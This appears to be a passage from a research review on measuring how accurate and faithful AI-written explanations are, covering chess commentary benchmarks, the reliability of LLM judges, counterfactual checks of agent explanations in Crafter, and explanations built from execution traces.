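The test set has 325 pairs of a position and a move. Of these, 75 come from a classic textbook and 50 from annotated games in the 2026 Candidates tournaments. The other 200 come from 100 positions where a program that predicts human play predicts a mistake, each paired once with the best move and once with the likely mistake. Only the 125 textbook and tournament pairs have lists of expert ideas. Each model received the position and the move, and wrote an explanation for a club player. Where the table gives two figures together, the first is the model's result without chess tools and the second is its result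 with them.

| Model | False sub-claims | Expert ideas covered | Bad-move F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% / 9.2% | 44.6% / 44.0% | 12.5 / 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% / 13.4% | 45.3% / 58.3% | 22.2 / 93.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% / 6.7% | 58.2% / 48.2% | 25.4 / 64.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% / 14.6% | 30.1% / 53.2% | 23.9 / 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% / not tested | 16.0% / not tested | 40.9 / not tested |
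| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% / not tested | 13.9% / not tested | 27.6 / not tested |

Access to tools cut GPT-5.4's error rate by more than half. Its share of entirely correct claims rose only from 53.9% to 59.4%, possibly because commentary written with tools includes more detail in each claim. The smaller models often put pieces on the wrong squares or suggested illegal moves. Models with tools mostly avoided these mistakes, and their remaining errors were mainly about tactics, such as overlooking a defence.

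The largest gains were in identifying bad moves. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticized 39 moves, but only five of them were among the 41 bad ones. For the other 36 bad moves, a reader would have got an explanation with no warning that the move was a mistake. With tools, the model identified all 41. Hebbar and colleagues point out that this mainly shows that the model can pass on an engine's evaluation.

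No model covered more than 58.3% of the experts' ideas, and tools made no difference to GPT-5.4's coverage. Gemini's coverage fell with tools, but only because it used up its allowed tool calls and wrote nothing for 25 of the 125 positions. The best commentary on each position from any model would together have covered 83.1%, so the models left out different ideas, and unreasonable expert lists don't fully explain the low scores. Part of the shortfall may still be unfair, since a commentary gets no credit for a sound line that the human annotator did not mention.

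These results are for models from the first half of 2026, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 from March and April. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since, so error rates are probably lower now, but few comparable measurements exist. Bhaskar and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.6-Sol in October, but their grades for its prose do not include an error rate for individual claims.

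*Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (Kim, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper whose team includes all four people who wrote ACT-Eval, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write chess commentary. A judge with chess tools checked the commentary. The error rate was 61.5% before training, 39.0% after training on commentary alone, and 23.2% when the model first learned to predict best moves, legal moves and the board after a move. The last figure is close to GPT-5.4's rate without tools, although the two studies may not have used the same positions. Even then, only about half of the model's claims were entirely correct. Training on the rules and consequences of moves therefore seems to make commentary more accurate, which is also the idea behind QUEEN's question stages.

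### How reliable the checker is

ACT-Eval uses a language model to split the text, choose the tools and interpret their output, so it can make mistakes even when that output is correct. Four players rated between 1800 and 2200 on Lichess judged 50 claims without seeing ACT-Eval's verdicts. They agreed with it 69% to 83% of the time, and with each other 73% to 91% of the time.

The average combines two very different rates: the players agreed with 83% to 94% of ACT-Eval's rejections but only 14% to 57% of its acceptances. The second range is rough because ACT-Eval accepted just 15 claims and the researchers counted a verdict of "mostly correct" as incorrect. But it suggests that many of the claims ACT-Eval accepts are wrong, so the true error rates could be well above those in the table.

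Tools make the judge better. All four players were highly confident that 29 of the claims were wrong. ACT-Eval missed 21% of these, and GPT-5.4 missed 48% when it checked them without tools. ACT-Eval would probably miss more in ordinary commentary, where it accepts a larger share of claims, because the researchers had chosen this sample so that 70% of the claims were ones it had rejected.

To check the scores for coverage of ideas, two of the players marked which expert ideas appeared in 25 commentaries. ACT-Eval's scores correlated with theirs at 0.73 and 0.75, while the two players' scores correlated with each other at 0.84. ACT-Eval's scores averaged lower, at 0.33 compared with the players' 0.41 and 0.47, so they are more useful for comparing models than as exact percentages.

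The error rates also depend on which model is the judge. Hebbar and colleagues repeated the checks with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, on commentary by three models with tools. The order stayed the same, with Gemini's commentary the most accurate under both judges, but each judge gave its own commentary a lower error rate than the other judge did. GPT-5.4's commentary had an error rate of 9.5% when GPT-5.4 judged it and 12.8% when Gemini did. Gemini's commentary had an error rate of 3.2% when Gemini judged it and 7.5% when GPT-5.4 did.

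In one case, GPT-5.4 and Gemini disagreed about the claim that, after a black knight moves to c6, White "cannot prevent" it from going to b4. GPT-5.4 tried several white replies, found that the knight could still reach b4, and marked the claim *false*, although this evidence supports it. Gemini examined the pawn move that would stop the knight, found that it seriously weakened White's position, and accepted the claim. Words such as "forced" and "cannot prevent" are central to explanations in adversarial settings. To check them, a judge has to consider all the opponent's reasonable replies and how much each would harm the opponent's position, which is harder than looking up where a piece is.

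Agreement among several judges adds little evidence when they make the same errors. *JuryProbe* (2026) examines panels of language models that accept the same false claims, and recommends checking acceptances with a high risk of shared error against outside evidence. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the independence of judges' errors as a separate part of reliability, along with the accuracy of their verdicts, their resistance to biases such as a preference for long answers, and whether others can audit the process.

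*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted errors into sequences of clinical actions and measured how well language model judges told the faulty versions from the sound ones. The best single judge scored 0.81, and a combination of six scored about 0.85. Judges gave the same verdict in 93.4% of repeated trials, but a judge can repeat a mistake as consistently as a correct answer.

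The same study shows that warnings are less reliable when errors are rare. If 1% of actions were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be right, compared with 63% if 5% were faulty. These figures fit a judge that catches about 84% of faults and wrongly flags about 2.5% of sound actions. Among 10,000 actions with 100 faults, it would give 84 correct warnings and about 250 false ones. Errors are much more common in chess commentary, so most warnings are right and undetected errors are the bigger problem. If commentary becomes very accurate, a larger share of a judge's warnings will be false.

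### Checking claims by running the agent again

ACT-Eval's tools contain no information about the agent that chose the move. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, a paper from May 2026, check claims against the agent itself. Their system is called FAX, for "faithful agentic XAI", where XAI stands for explainable AI. It works as follows:

1. A language model gathers evidence about the agent's decision with several tools and drafts an explanation. Some of the tools only estimate which features or moments mattered, so their results can be wrong.
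2. The model splits the draft into claims and notes the evidence for each.
3. For each doubtful claim, it plans a change to the state that should alter the agent's action, or leave it the same, if the claim is true.
4. A program makes the change and runs the agent's policy on the new state, up to three times per claim. The language model then marks the claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
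5. The model rewrites the explanation. It can keep corroborated claims, but has to remove or correct refuted ones and either omit inconclusive ones or state them with caution.

Suppose a draft explanation is that the agent made a stone pickaxe to mine iron. FAX can remove the iron from the state and run the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX treats the claim as refuted.

This test is useful, but it can reject a true claim. If an agent has two reasons for an action and either is sufficient, removing one won't change the action. An influence can also be real but too weak to change the action. In the g3 puzzle, for example, an effect of the average size Jenner and colleagues measured would still leave the knight sacrifice ranked first. A chess version of FAX should therefore compare move probabilities, not just the chosen moves.

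The CRAFTER-XAI-Bench benchmark uses Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers trained three agents with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. These unusual aims make the agents harder to explain from general knowledge of the game. Each of the 41 scenarios has a game state and a question, such as why the agent collects wood or when it will sleep.

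To score an explanation, a second copy of the language model reads it and writes five predictions. Each prediction consists of a claim from the explanation, a change to the state, and the action the agent should then take. The benchmark makes each change, runs the agent, and counts how many of the five predicted actions match what the agent does. The score therefore does not depend on how convincing the model finds the explanation.

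| Method | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model alone | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model free to use the tools | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| FAX without the claim checks | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of checks | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

On its own, the language model wrote nearly perfect prose that was of little use for predicting the agent's behavior. Giving it tools hardly helped, because the tools' output was unreliable and the model turned it into equally fluent text.

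FAX might have improved simply because it rewrites its draft, so in the version with general reflection, the model reconsidered the same drafts without testing any claims. This made no difference, while testing the claims raised the score by 0.22 and improved it in 34 of the 41 scenarios. However, FAX also runs the agent many more times than the other methods. The study has no control with as many extra runs that aren't aimed at particular claims, so some of the gain may come from the additional information. FAX also used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 without the checks.

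### What a score of 0.46 means

FAX's score of 46% can differ from the share of statements in its explanations that were true, because a true statement can lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose an explanation correctly says that the agent is collecting wood because it has none. The evaluator gives the agent six pieces of wood and predicts that it will move left. The agent stops collecting wood but moves up, so the prediction fails. A false statement can also lead to a correct prediction by luck, and some true statements lead to no prediction.

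The scores for a single set of explanations confirm this. FAX's explanations scored 0.46 in the main evaluation and 0.40 when the same model evaluated them again, because it wrote different predictions. They scored 0.28 when the smaller Qwen3-8B evaluated them. The scores changed even though the share of true statements in the explanations stayed the same. FAX had the highest score every time, so the comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the individual scores.

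Even this comparison may favour FAX. The evaluator draws its predictions from each explanation, so an explanation that describes a few simple, tested behaviours can lead to easier predictions than one that describes a broad strategy. Given the explanation "without iron, the agent collects stone", the evaluator can remove the iron and predict that the agent will collect stone. In a separate test on tables of data, Kim, Mun and colleagues gave such copied predictions only 0.3 of their normal weight, but they don't describe doing this for Crafter. They suggest adding a fixed set of new states, the same for every explanation, which would be a fairer test. They also did not test human readers.

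The tests on tables of data show why the choice of agent matters. The models to be explained predicted outcomes such as diabetes, and a random explanation would score about 0.5. The language model alone scored 0.74, slightly ahead of FAX at 0.70, presumably because it could predict what any sensible model would do. The researchers then removed each model's most important input, such as glucose for diabetes, and retrained it. FAX scored 0.71 on the new models, while the language model alone fell to 0.60 according to the table of results, or 0.68 according to the text. Readers who know good chess can likewise predict a strong agent's moves without using the explanation.

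Crafter also has no strategic opponent, only monsters that can attack the agent but do not study its strategy or set traps for it. In chess, a change to the board can alter the opponent's best reply as well as the feature under test. In the g3 puzzle, an experimenter could move Black's queen off the diagonal that leads to g1 and see whether Leela's network still prefers the sacrifice. But the queen would also attack and defend different squares from its new position, so a change in preference might have several causes. The experimenter would need to try several queen moves and compare them. Leela's input also includes the seven previous positions, which must be consistent with the altered board.

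### One claim, two verdicts

The two kinds of check can give opposite results, as in the position where BT4 preferred a pawn capture on g7 to an immediate mate on h7. The claim "White's pawn on g2 is a reason to prefer the pawn capture" is false when checked against the game, because the queen mates at once and no other move can be better. But BT4's behavior supports the claim, because it strongly preferred the mate once Lin and colleagues had removed the pawn.

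By contrast, the claim "The queen mates on h7 because the bishop on d3 protects it" is true of the game but cannot be BT4's reason for choosing the pawn capture. A commentary would score higher on ACT-Eval for including the sentence about the bishop and lower for including the one about the g2 pawn. That scoring suits a student who wants to learn the mate, but a developer who wants to know why BT4 missed it needs the sentence about the pawn.

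In Parfenova's test with endgame puzzles, GPT-4.1-mini's explanations also fitted its own decisions much better than they fitted the puzzles. When the model read its explanations with direct mentions of the move removed, it identified the move it had chosen in 38% to 40% of cases, but the correct solution in only 6% to 9%.

However, the same model wrote and read the explanations in this test, and it may have tended to choose the same moves in both roles. Other models rarely identified the chosen move, so much of the original success probably came from this shared tendency rather than from the explanations.

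### Explaining an agent from its log

Rerunning an agent on altered states requires access to the agent. Sometimes only an *execution trace* is available, a log of what the agent did and what information it received. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, September 2026) turns such logs into explanations. Its agents are language models that answer questions with tools such as web search and a calculator, and they have no opponents.

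The method first splits the user's question into separate requirements, such as finding a particular date. For each step and requirement, it then records three things:

- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled
- whether the agent's own earlier text supports it
- whether the output of a tool supports it

If the agent moves on as though it had found the date, but neither its notes nor any search result contains one, the report labels that step "ungrounded". A language model proposes the report's entries and must cite the relevant part of the log for each. A program then discards any entry whose citation does not exist or is of the wrong type. A language model writes a narrative from the resulting report, not from the log.

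Vineis and colleagues processed 548 traces and had a human annotator work through 32 of them in detail. Their reports reproduced 82% of the annotator's entries on average, compared with 6% when a language model filled in the same form in one attempt. An entry counted as wrong if any detail in it was wrong. Human judges found none of the 32 narratives from the full method unfaithful to the log, but they found 12 of 23 unfaithful when a language model had summarized the log directly.

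People compared each narrative with the original trace, while the language model judge received only a structured report. When Vineis and colleagues' method produced that report, the judge flagged 14 of the 16 narratives that people considered unfaithful to the trace. The published percentages imply that it also flagged about 20 that people considered acceptable. But it was too lenient on overall quality, approving 83% of the direct summaries, compared with 22% approved by people.

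Neither the people nor the language model had access to the agent's hidden state. The log can include the agent's written reflections, which the method counts as evidence of what the agent knew. But a reflection may be a rationalization, in which case a narrative that reports it accurately will repeat a false reason. Vineis and colleagues say that their method can explain only the behaviour and evidence in the log.

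A log would still settle some claims about game-playing agents. It would show a single run of the network, which would refute the sentence "The network played out all 38 legal moves". It could also confirm that LLAMIA requested an assessment of the rook retreat before calling it a mistake. But for a network that plays without search, a log would normally contain only the position, the move probabilities and the evaluation, so it could not show why BT4 missed the mate.
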